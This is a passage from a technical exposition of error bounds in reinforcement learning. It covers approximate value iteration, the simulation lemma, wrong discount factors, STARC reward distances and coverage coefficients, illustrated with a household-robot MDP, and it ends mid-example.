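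δ is hard to compute because it is a maximum over all states. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* uses the example of a network of machines, each either working or broken. A network of 30 machines has more than a billion states. The paper shows how to find the maximum without listing every state when each machine depends directly on only a few others. In other problems, engineers can average the residual over a sample of states, but *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) finds that minimising this average works well only if the sample matches the states that an optimal policy visits.

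### Errors that return at every round

So far we have treated V̂ as a finished estimate. In practice, an algorithm computes it over many iterations and can introduce a new error in each.

Without errors, each round of value iteration shrinks the distance to V* by a factor of γ. From a formula in the lecture notes *Value Iteration and Our First Lower Bound*, about 920 rounds are enough to get from zero to within 0.01 of V* when γ = 0.99. But if there are too many states for a table, each round has to fit some simpler function to the new values. Suppose this adds an error of up to ε per round. The old errors shrink while new ones arrive, and the total approaches at most

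ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ)

Acting greedily on the result can then lose up to 2γε/(1−γ)², or 198 when ε = 0.01. The same bound applies to policy iteration, which estimates the value of its current policy, switches to the greedy policy for that estimate, and repeats. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, credit the bound for policy iteration to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*.

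This bound can't be improved, although it looks like another case of wasteful chaining and Scherrer and Lesner report that people commonly thought it too conservative for practical use. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had an example that attains the bound for policy iteration, and Scherrer and Lesner showed that the same example attains it for value iteration.

The example is a corridor of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with rewards shifted to lie between 0 and 1, which changes nothing important. In every state except the first, the agent can move one place towards state 1 and earn 1, or stay put and earn less. In state 1 it earns 1 forever, so always moving is optimal and every state is worth 100. Staying earns almost as much as moving near state 1 (0.99 in state 2), but close to 0.01 far down the corridor.

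The initial values are correct, and each round adds errors of at most 0.005 to values of about 100. In the first round, state 1 comes out 0.005 too low and state 2 comes out 0.005 too high. As in the two-state example, staying in state 2 then ties with moving, and a policy that stays there loses 0.99. In the next round, the Bellman equation shifts these errors one state down the corridor, slightly discounted, and new errors add to them. The false tie is now in state 3, where staying loses more. After 100 rounds the worst state loses about 63, and the loss approaches 99 out of 100 as the rounds continue.

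In the reward case, all the value errors came from one fixed R̂. Here the algorithm can make a different error in every round, and these errors need not all be consistent with a single reward close to R.

Scherrer and Lesner found a remedy that requires only extra memory. Value iteration produces a greedy policy in every round, and users normally keep only the last one. They propose keeping the last m policies and running them in rotation, newest first. In the corridor, the newest policy stays in one bad state. The policy before it stays in a different state, so the agent moves on at the next step and keeps moving until it reaches state 1, incurring the loss from the mistake once instead of forever.

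With m policies in rotation, the limiting loss is at most

2γε/[(1−γ)(1−γᵐ)]

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 with one policy, 20.7 with ten and 3.1 with a hundred, and it approaches 1.98 as m grows. Policy iteration needs a larger change, because it must estimate the value of the rotating policy and not just of the latest one. Scherrer and Lesner conjectured that their limiting bound was tight, and *Nonstationary Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* later proved a matching lower bound for every m. Every finite MDP has an optimal policy with no memory, but that theorem concerns exact solutions. When solutions are approximate, a policy that changes over time can limit the damage from errors that a fixed policy would repeat.

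The corridor's errors were chosen to be as harmful as possible, but ordinary fitting methods can do just as badly. State aggregation, a simple method, sorts the states into groups and gives each group a single value. *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that if optimal values within a group never differ by more than ε, the estimates are within ε/(1−γ) of V* in every state. This is one of the few uniform guarantees on values that come from a property of the problem. Combining it with Singh and Yee's bound again produces two horizon factors, and *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* (Van Roy, 2005) shows that this also can't be improved if the fit weights all states equally.

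Van Roy also shows that a different weighting removes one of the factors. If each state's weight is the share of time that the resulting policy spends there in the long run, the average loss under those weights is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the smallest error that any such grouped estimate could achieve. The weights and the policy depend on each other, and sometimes no solution satisfies both. Adding a little randomness to the policy guarantees a solution and only slightly increases the bound, but Van Roy leaves open whether the natural algorithm converges to it.

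*Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2013) gives an example in which approximate policy iteration never converges because the weights used to fit the values change with the policy. The example has four states in a row, with a reward of 1 in each of the two middle states. The actions "left" and "right" work 90% of the time and otherwise move the agent the opposite way. The algorithm fits a parabola to the values, weighting each state by the share of time the current policy spends there. It starts with the policy "always go right", which spends 89% of its time in the rightmost state and about 0.1% in the leftmost. The fit is so poor on the left that it gives the leftmost state a higher value than its neighbour, and the greedy policy becomes "always go left". By symmetry, the next round leads back to "always go right", and the algorithm alternates between the two forever. With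 equal weights on all four states, it reaches the optimal policy in two rounds.

Equal weights therefore fix Koller and Parr's algorithm but worsen Van Roy's guarantee by a horizon factor. The results are compatible because Van Roy's guarantee applies only once the weights match the policy that the fit produces, and in the four-state example the weights always come from the previous policy.

An algorithm can avoid these repeated fitting errors by first estimating the rewards and transition probabilities, then solving the resulting MDP accurately. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that popular methods that learn values without a model often have losses that grow with the square of the horizon, while the loss from planning in a learned model grows linearly. The fitting errors in the learned model stay fixed during planning, as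 the error in a single wrong reward did.

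## The simulation lemma: when the model of the world is wrong too

An agent that plans in a learned model has usually estimated the transition probabilities as well as the rewards, so it picks a policy in one MDP and runs it in another. The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's value can differ between the two.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the lemma for an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment. Earlier guarantees for such agents held only in the limit of endless experience, and Kearns and Singh wanted a finite bound on the number of steps. In their algorithm, E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), a state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to have good estimates. The agent builds an MDP from the known states, lumps all the others into one extra state, and solves this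 MDP twice, once for the policy that earns the most within the known states and once for the policy most likely to reach the extra state, where the agent will learn something new. Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of the two policies is always worth running, because any policy that earns much more than is possible within the known states must have a fair chance of leaving them soon.

The agent does all of this planning in the estimated MDP, so it needs its estimated returns to be roughly right for every policy it might consider, including ones it has never tried. The simulation lemma guarantees this if the estimated rewards and transition probabilities are accurate enough.

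To get every value right to within 1 in an MDP with two states and γ = 0.99, the original lemma requires each reward and transition probability to be correct to about one part in 180 billion, ignoring constant factors. This didn't matter for the proof, which only needed the accuracy requirement to grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The version most papers now use requires one part in 10,000 for the same guarantee.

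### Statement and proof

The modern version measures transition error by L1 distance. For a given state and action, this is the sum of the absolute differences between the two MDPs' probabilities for each next state. If sorting always keeps the household robot in the storeroom, but the model has it ending up in the kitchen 1% of the time, the L1 distance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Half of this, 0.01, is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place.

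Let ε_R be the uniform error of the rewards and ε_T the largest L1 distance over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy π and every state s

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

where V̂^π is the value of π in the estimated MDP.

The proof compares the Bellman equations for π in the two MDPs. Let D be the largest difference between V^π and V̂^π in any state. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. The values of the next states differ by at most D, which the discount reduces to γD. That leaves the effect of averaging the same values with different probabilities. The model misplaces at most ε_T/2 of the probability, and moving it from the best state to the worst changes the average by at most ε_T/2 times 1/(1−γ), the full range of values. Therefore

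D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives the lemma. The policy can also have a memory: *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves a version for policies that depend on everything that has happened so far.

Transition error carries an extra horizon factor because a wrong transition puts the process in the wrong state, which can change every reward from then on. A wrong reward affects the total only at the step where it occurs. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, an ε_T of 0.02 can do as much damage as a reward error of 0.99 at every step.

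This comparison with reward error is exact. *Approximate Planning* derives an identity that, in the notation used here, reads

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) × Σ d̂^π(s,a) × [R̂(s,a) − R(s,a) + γ Σ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) V^π(s′)]

where Ĵ(π) is now the return of π in the estimated MDP and d̂^π is its occupancy distribution there. (Lecture slides by Jamieson give the same identity in matrix form for the case where the rewards are known.) A transition error therefore acts like a reward error equal to the discounted mistake in the expected next value.

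The harm from a transition error depends on where the misplaced probability goes, as two models with ε_T = 0.02 show. If the model wrongly sends the sorting robot to the kitchen 1% of the time, the robot can walk straight back, and the estimated value of the storeroom is 59.4 instead of 60. If the model instead has the robot break down 1% of the time and earn nothing forever after, the estimate is 30.2.

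### Counting misplaced probability only once

With γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02, the lemma allows a value error of 100, which is the entire range of possible values. Lobel and Parr traced much of this looseness to the recursion, which counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, as if all of it were still in the right place. The total reaches 100% after 100 steps and an impossible 200% after 200.

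An alternative is to track the overlap between the two state distributions, which is the sum over states of the smaller of the state's probabilities in the two MDPs. The overlap starts at 1, since both processes begin in the same state, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. With ε_T = 0.02, this lower bound is 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200. The corresponding upper bound on the probability outside the overlap approaches 100% but never exceeds it.

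The rest is short. Where the distributions overlap, expected rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the remaining probability they differ by at most 1, because the worst case is earning 1 in one MDP and 0 in the other. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most

1 − (1−ε_R)(1−ε_T/2)ᵗ

and adding this up over all steps with weights γᵗ gives

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

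A two-state example shows that this bound is the best possible. In the true process, each state leads only to itself, and the reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. In the model, the good state has a reward of 1 − ε_R and moves to the bad state with probability ε_T/2. The good state's true value is 1/(1−γ) and its value in the model is (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)), so the difference equals the bound.

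In this example the transition error works like lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − ε_T/2). If we treat discounting as a 1% chance of halting at each step, an ε_T of 0.02 raises that chance to 1.99%, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

The policy loss is at most twice the value error, by the same three-bracket argument as for a wrong reward. The table uses γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.01. With this γ, no policy can lose more than 100.

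| Transition error ε_T | Value error, older bound | Value error, exact bound | Policy loss, older bound doubled | Policy loss, exact bound doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.002 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 50.3 | 200 | 100.5 |
| 0.2 | 991 | 90.9 | 1,982 | 181.8 |

With ε_T = 0, both versions reduce to the bound for a wrong reward alone. For small ε_T they nearly agree, because the older bound is the linear approximation to the exact one. The doubled bounds no longer guarantee anything once they pass 100, which happens at an ε_T of about 0.0099 for the older version and 0.0198 for the exact one. Transition probabilities have to be much more accurate than rewards, because an ε_T of only 0.0002 adds about as much to the bound as the reward error of 0.01.

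The doubled bound is close to exact, though doubling an exact bound does not always give another exact one. Suppose an agent can work, which earns 1 per step, or wait, which earns 0, and neither choice ever changes the state. The model has rewards of 0.99 for working and 0.01 for waiting. It also gives working a 1% chance per step of leading to a state where the agent earns 0 forever, and waiting a 1% chance per step of leading to one where it earns 1 per step forever. The reward and transition errors are within ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02. In the model, working forever is worth 49.7 and waiting forever is worth 50.3, so the agent waits and loses the full value of 100 that it would have got by working.

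The result is similar for smaller errors. At ε_T = 0.002, the model can reduce the value of working to 90.1. The alternative can earn 0.901 per step forever in the model, while in reality it earns 0.891 per step and has a 0.1% chance per step of ending up in the worthless state. The agent then chooses the alternative, which is truly worth 81.1, and loses 18.9, compared with the doubled bound of 19.8.

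Using the model's values in Singh and Yee's bound would again give a looser result than necessary. Csáji and Monostori (2008) do this in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, for controllers whose model is inaccurate or out of date, and their transition term has three horizon factors. For ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.002, their bound on the loss is about 4,100.

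No result can improve on Lobel and Parr's value bound if ε_R, ε_T and γ are all we know. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from training the model differently, not from better analysis of the gap. The older reasoning is still common. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the linear bound as the standard lemma, and *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) lets the distance between the state distributions grow by the same amount at every step. The older reasoning usually does no harm when errors are tiny or horizons are short.

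For a fixed deadline of H steps without discounting, the older bound on the value error is ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H−1)/4. With H = 100, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02, this bound is 50.5, and the overlap argument reduces it to 37.2. Tasks that end only when the agent reaches a goal need more care, because a policy that reaches the goal in the model might never reach it in reality. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) gives a version of the lemma for such tasks, which also has to establish that the policy's expected total cost stays finite.

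### A wrong discount factor

The discount factor itself can also be wrong. Csáji and Monostori prove that if two MDPs differ only in their discount factors, γ and γ̂, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their optimal values differ by at most

|γ − γ̂|/((1−γ)(1−γ̂))

If the true discount factor is 0.99, the error bound is 50 when the planner uses 0.98 and 900 when it uses 0.999. Unlike with a reward error, no fixed multiple of the error in the discount factor bounds the resulting error in value. In an MDP with a single state that always earns 1, the value is 1 when the discount factor is 0 and grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1, even though the discount factor changes by less than 1.

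These are differences in value, and a planner can get the values badly wrong and still choose the right actions. To bound the policy loss, we can use another of Csáji and Monostori's results, which converts a wrong discount factor into a wrong reward. Planning with γ̂ has the same solution as planning with the correct γ and the reward

R(s,a) + (γ̂ − γ) Σ P(s′|s,a) V̂*(s′)

where V̂* is the optimal value function under γ̂. With 0.98 in place of 0.99, values are at most 50, so the altered reward is too low by somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The sharper reward bound, which depends on the spread of the errors, then limits the loss to 0.5/0.01 = 50. The household robot would lose nothing, since its best policy is the same under both discount factors.

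Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a model estimated from data is poor, planning with a discount factor below the true one, and so over a shorter horizon, can produce a better policy. With a longer horizon, more policies are optimal for some choice of transitions, so errors in the estimated transitions can make more bad policies look best.

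*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculates a loss bound for random MDPs with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. With fewer than 50,000 samples, the bound is lowest for a planning discount of 0, which ignores the transitions. It is lowest at the true discount factor only with more than 900,000 samples. These figures describe an upper bound, so the discount that works best in practice may differ. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) derives a bound that is tighter if the model meets a quality condition. It also finds that model error matters little when the agent's actions hardly affect the next state.

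### Continuous states

L1 distance is a poor measure of error when states are continuous. Suppose a robot's model predicts its next position with an error of exactly one centimetre. Because the predicted and true positions differ, the L1 distance is 2, the largest possible, and it would be the same if the model had placed the robot in another building. More data may not help. A model built directly from recorded positions puts all its probability on those points, but a smooth true distribution gives any finite set of points probability zero, so the L1 distance stays at 2 however many positions the robot records.

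Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, measure transition error by its consequences instead. Let Δ be the largest mistake, over all states and actions, that the wrong transition probabilities cause in the expected next value, using V̂*, now the optimal value function of the approximate model. They prove that

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2ε_R/(1−γ) + 2γΔ/(1−γ)

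where π̂ is optimal for the approximate model. The second horizon factor has not really gone away, because Δ can be as large as ε_T/2 times the range of values. But it can also be much smaller. When the model wrongly sends the robot from the storeroom to the kitchen 1% of the time, Δ is only 0.006, and the loss is at most about 1.2. Doubling Lobel and Parr's bound gives 99.5 for the same model, since L1 distance does not reflect how similar the two rooms are in value.

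The planner has already computed V̂*, so Δ depends on how well the model predicts the average of one known function. Zhou and colleagues also give a bound that uses the true V* instead, but its reward term has an extra horizon factor.

A more general measure is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. This distance is one centimetre for the model that is off by a centimetre. If V̂* changes by at most 1 per metre, Δ is at most 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 the transition error adds at most 1.98 to the loss.

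This works only if nearby states have similar values. Zhou and colleagues assume that rewards change gradually with the state, and that discounting offsets any growth in the distance between nearby states from one step to the next. Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) had already obtained the main discounted results in *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost*. They also treat problems where the cost of a step has no upper limit, such as a queue that can grow forever. The largest error over all states may be infinite in these problems, so they give states different weights.

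*On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows when a transition error needs a full second horizon factor. It considers worlds without randomness, in which a policy that responds smoothly to the state can multiply a small displacement by at most some factor c at each step. A reward error still contributes ε_R/(1−γ) to the value error. The contribution of a transition error is proportional to

1/((1−γ)(1−γc))

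With γ = 0.99, the part involving c is 100 when displacements stay the same size (c = 1) and about 2 when they halve at every step. If displacements grow by more than about 1% per step, the bound no longer applies.

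## When a small bound means a small harm

With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2% of the highest possible return, whatever γ is. But few tasks allow a return close to that, so the bound can be a much larger percentage of the best achievable return.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) argues for dividing the loss by the task's range, which is the return of the best policy minus the return of the worst. A loss only slightly smaller than the range is a near-total failure, however small it looks in absolute terms. When the household robot starts in the kitchen, its best policy earns 59.4 and its worst, walking back and forth between the rooms, earns 0, so a loss of 2 would be 3.4% of the range. If every reward instead lay between 0.50 and 0.52, so that returns ran from 50 to 52, a loss of 2 would still be only about 4% of the best return, but it would be the whole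 range, and the robot would be following the worst possible policy.

### A distant goal

The difference matters most when rewards are rare. Suppose an agent stands at one end of a corridor and can walk forward or stand still at each step. Its only reward is 1, received once, after 100 steps of walking. With γ = 0.99, that reward is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, at the start. No policy can lose more than that, so the bound of 200ε is informative only if ε is below about 0.0018.

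Above that threshold, the agent can lose all the value. Suppose R̂ is ε too high for standing still, and ε too low for walking and for whatever happens after the goal. Standing still forever then has a learned return of 100ε, and walking to the goal has 0.366 − 100ε. At ε = 0.002 these are 0.2 and 0.166, so the agent never moves.

| γ | Value of the goal at the start | Bound with ε = 0.01 | Bound is informative if ε is below |
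|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.000027 | 0.2 | 0.0000013 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 2 | 0.0018 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 20 | 0.00045 |

For a goal 100 steps away, a discount factor of 0.99 very nearly maximises the reward error that can be tolerated, because a lower factor reduces the goal's discounted value and a higher one lets errors add up for longer.

The top row also shows that an agent can fail completely and lose very little value. With γ = 0.9, an agent that never reaches the goal loses only 0.000027, so a guarantee that the loss is below 0.0001 would not rule out this failure. Singh and Yee give this warning about their own bounds. If the only aim is to reach a goal and the discount factor is small enough, a policy that goes straight there and one that never arrives can have nearly the same value, so they advise choosing the rewards and the discount factor with care. Multiplying the goal reward by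 1,000 would make the loss 1,000 times larger, but it would improve the guarantee only if the error in the learned reward grew by less than that.

### When the loss is zero

The bound can also be far larger than the actual loss. In the same corridor, with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0015, the bound is 0.3, or 82% of the maximum possible loss, but the actual loss is zero. An optimal policy for R̂ needs neither memory nor randomness, so from the start the agent either walks all the way or stops somewhere and stays there forever. Walking all the way loses nothing, and stopping would lose 0.37, which the bound rules out.

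The same reasoning works in any finite MDP. If every suboptimal deterministic policy loses more than 2ε/(1−γ) from at least one starting state, then π̂ must be optimal. Five of the household robot's six policies are suboptimal, and each loses at least 9.4 from one of the rooms. Any ε below 0.047 is therefore harmless.

Larger problems have too many policies to list, but we can check a stronger condition one state at a time. Suppose that in every state the best action's Q* exceeds that of the next best by more than 2ε/(1−γ). Then π̂ is optimal. The proof takes two lines, with Q̂* for the optimal action values under R̂:

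Replacing R with R̂ changes every policy's return by at most ε/(1−γ) for any starting state and first action, so Q̂* is within ε/(1−γ) of Q*.

Hence Q̂*(s,a*) ≥ Q*(s,a*) − ε/(1−γ) > Q*(s,a) + ε/(1−γ) ≥ Q̂*(s,a) for the best action a* and any other action a.

(If several actions tie for best, R̂ can break the tie either way at no cost, and only the margin over the remaining actions matters.)

The second line applies the margin condition for V̂ to action values. Errors smaller than half the gap between the values of the best and next-best actions cause no loss of value. Farahmand proves this for two actions in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, and *A Statistical Analysis of Polyak-Ruppert Averaged Q-learning* (2021) proves it for any number.

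It is hard for every state to meet this condition. An action that leaves the agent where it was wastes one step, which loses at most 1 in value when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a single such action anywhere in the MDP means that the condition can hold only if ε is below 0.005. For the robot, the smallest gap is the 0.094 lost by cleaning the kitchen once, so the condition requires ε below 0.00047, a hundredth of the true threshold. The condition is so strict because it compares the loss from a single mistake with a reward error added up over the whole horizon, although a fixed policy would repeat the mistake at every step.

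Farahmand also treats problems where some gaps are small, as long as small gaps are rare. Weight the states by how often an optimal policy visits them in the long run, and suppose that the share of states with a non-zero gap of at most t is no more than a constant times t^ζ, where ζ is a number that describes the problem. If the action values have a uniform error of e, the average loss is then at most a constant times e^(1+ζ). With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts this bound to a quarter. Smaller errors help twice, because they can mislead the agent in fewer states and because each mistake they cause costs at most 2e. (The constant is finite only if other policies don't spend time in places that the optimal policy never visits.)

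Farahmand ran value iteration on a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ = 0.95. The loss shrank roughly as the error to the power 1.85, so when the error fell by a factor of 100, the loss fell by a factor of about 5,000.

### Scale and shaping

Uniform distance depends on the scale of the rewards. R and 2R rank all policies identically, yet the distance between them equals the largest reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that εR and −εR rank policies in opposite orders, yet we can bring them as close together as we like by making ε small. For example, if the robot's true rewards were a hundredth of their usual size, sorting would earn 0.006, and a learned reward with every sign flipped would differ from the true one by at most 0.012. Optimising this learned reward, the robot would walk back and forth forever and earn nothing, when it could have earned 0.594. The bound still holds,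 but it is 2.4, which is four times the range.

We can easily correct a difference in scale by rescaling R̂ before applying the bound, because multiplying R̂ by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal for it. Suppose raters gave marks out of 2 and R̂ is within 0.02 of 2R everywhere. The error for sorting could be as large as 0.62, which gives a bound of 124. Halving R̂ reduces the error to at most 0.01 and the bound to 2.

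Another harmless change is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The return of every policy from s₀ shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

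Engineers deliberately add shaping rewards to guide a learner toward a goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) show that potentials based on distance or subgoals can cut learning time substantially. They also trace some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that were not derived from a potential.

If the robot's kitchen has a potential of 0 and its storeroom a potential of 10, leaving the kitchen now earns 9.9 and leaving the storeroom earns −10. Sorting earns 0.5, restacking earns 0, and cleaning still earns 0.5. The uniform error is 10 and the bound is 2,000, although this shaped reward ranks the policies exactly as R does. Subtracting the shaping reduces both the error and the bound to zero.

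In general, any positive number c and any potential Φ give a valid bound:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2/(1−γ) × max over s,a of |cR̂(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − R(s,a)|

We can therefore use the smallest error we find. Finding the best c and Φ is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. The search requires the true reward R, so it is useful in proofs and in tests where engineers know R, but not when they have only R̂.

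Ng, Harada and Russell prove that no other kind of change keeps the optimal policy in every MDP. In a particular MDP, many other changes can be harmless. Skalse and Abate describe all of them. Each state can be given any new value, as long as the rewards make the optimal actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short of it by any amount. For example, a penalty of 1,000,000 for restacking would not alter the robot's best policy. Rescaling and shaping can bring this reward no closer to R than about 0.3, which gives a bound of 60, everything the robot could earn. But the proof of the bound requires only that π̂ is optimal for R̂, so we can replace R̂ with any other reward that has the same optimal policy. Here that includes R itself, which makes the bound zero.

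### STARC distances

Skalse and colleagues put every reward into a standard form before comparing it with another. They call the resulting family of distances STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison. Calculating a STARC distance takes three steps.

1. Remove shaping. One method is to fix some policy π and replace R(s,a) with R(s,a) − V^π(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V^π(s′), which is the gain from taking action a once instead of following π.
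2. Divide the result by a measure of its size, such as the range of returns.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for instance by their largest difference.

Here π is the policy that cleans in the kitchen and sorts in the storeroom. After the first step, the rewards are 0 for cleaning and sorting, 9.4 for leaving the kitchen, −0.5 for restacking and −10.5 for leaving the storeroom. The shaped reward with 9.9 for leaving the kitchen gives the same five numbers after this step. The second step removes the difference between R and 2R.

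Write d for the distance. Skalse and colleagues prove an upper bound on the normalised loss: if the learned return of π₂ is at least as high as that of π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × d × (max J − min J)

The constant U depends on the environment and on the choices made in the three steps, but not on the two rewards. If we divide by the range in the second step and use the largest difference in the third, the three-bracket proof gives U = 2/(1−γ). The result is then the familiar bound, expressed as a fraction of that range. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proves an upper bound for a different distance, but only for policies that are optimal for one of the two rewards.

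STARC distances also have a lower bound. For some positive constant L, which again does not depend on the rewards, there are two policies such that moving from one to the other does not reduce the learned return but lowers the true return by at least L × d × (max J − min J). Raw uniform error has no such lower bound, because R and 2R can differ by a large amount and still rank all policies alike. With both bounds, the worst normalised loss is small if and only if d is small, and d is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike. Any two distances that satisfy both bounds agree up to constant factors, so no other such distance can be better by more than a constant factor.

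A geometric picture makes this plausible. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its occupancies. The return is then a linear function of the point, so each reward defines a direction in which returns rise fastest. Shaping does not change this direction within the set of possible points, and rescaling changes only the steepness. The remaining difference between R and R̂ is the angle between their directions, which every STARC distance matches up to constant factors. To prove the lower bound, Skalse and colleagues fit a small ball inside the set and pick two opposite points on it that have the same learned return. The larger the angle, the more the true returns of these points differ.

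But the worst pair of policies may not include π̂. With the fine of 1,000,000 for restacking, the distance from R is large because the learned reward misranks bad policies, even though optimising it fully loses no value. The distance matters more to engineers who stop training early, since they may end up with any policy that improves the learned return.

The constants can also make the bounds loose. Suppose R̂ is 0.01 too high for everything in the kitchen and 0.01 too low for everything in the storeroom. Under π, the learned value is then 1 too high in the kitchen and 1 too low in the storeroom. After the first step, the two rewards therefore differ by 1.98 for moving from the kitchen to the storeroom, almost two hundred times the original error, and the guarantee weakens accordingly. Skalse and colleagues note that the bounds are tighter if the first step makes the standard form as small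 as possible, though this is harder to compute.

In tests on small random MDPs, the distances tracked actual losses fairly well. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. The correlation between distance and the loss from optimising the wrong reward was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that ignores the transition probabilities. Using sums of absolute differences instead of Euclidean lengths raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

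They also estimated distances by sampling in Reacher, a simulated task with continuous states in which an arm has to reach a target. The estimated distance for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign flipped, for which the exact distance is 2. The order is right, so the estimates could help engineers choose between candidate rewards. But an estimate of 0.90 for a harmless change is far too inaccurate to use in the upper bound.

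## Average error and the states a policy visits

The bound 2ε/(1−γ) requires a limit on the largest error, but fitting a reward to data normally makes only the average error small. This average, e, is the mean of |R̂ − R| under the data distribution D. The harm from reward error depends on the average error under the policy's own occupancy distribution, so a small e helps only if the policy spends its time on roughly the inputs that D contains.

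### The coverage coefficient

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, turn this into a bound with a coverage coefficient K, the largest factor by which a policy's visits can exceed the frequency of the same inputs in the data. Suppose that at every time step, neither π* nor π̂ has more than K × D(s,a) probability of being in any state s and taking action a. Then

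J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2Ke/(1−γ)

To prove it, note that an occupancy distribution is a weighted average of the distributions at the separate steps, so it obeys the same limit: d^π(s,a) ≤ K × D(s,a). The true and learned returns of either policy therefore differ by at most

(1/(1−γ)) × Σ d^π(s,a) |R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)| ≤ (K/(1−γ)) × Σ D(s,a) |R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)| = Ke/(1−γ)

This takes the place of ε/(1−γ) in the two outer brackets of the earlier proof, and the middle bracket is still at most 0. (Gleave and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, which changes nothing in the argument.)

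The proof needs the limit to hold only for the occupancy distributions, which can make K much smaller. When the household robot starts in the kitchen, its best policy leaves at the first step with certainty. Leaving the kitchen makes up 10% of the data, so the step-by-step K is at least 1/0.10, or 10. Over the whole run, however, the robot spends 1% of its discounted time leaving the kitchen and 99% sorting. Sorting makes up 40% of the data, so the largest ratio is 0.99/0.40, or about 2.5.

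Each policy can also have its own coefficient, and the sum of the coefficients then replaces 2K. Under the learned reward that overrated restacking, the robot goes to the storeroom and restacks forever. It spends 99% of its time restacking, which makes up 1% of the data, so this policy's coefficient is 99. With the average error of 0.01, the bound is about 101, and the actual loss is 49.5.

K is at least 1 because both distributions sum to 1. If D is uniform over N state-action pairs, K is at most N. N times the average error is the sum of all the errors, which is at least as large as the largest one, so when K = N the bound is no better than 2ε/(1−γ).

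If D leaves out a pair that either policy uses, K is infinite, and more labels don't necessarily help. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers an algorithm that picks examples for people to label from a fixed pool of recorded behaviour. If the pool lacks a feature that the optimal policy relies on, no way of picking examples can make up for it.

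### One bad pair in a million

Suppose an MDP has a million state-action pairs and D is uniform over them. All but one have a true reward of 0.9, which R̂ matches. The remaining pair leads back to its own state, so an agent can repeat it forever. Its true reward is 0 and its learned reward is 1.

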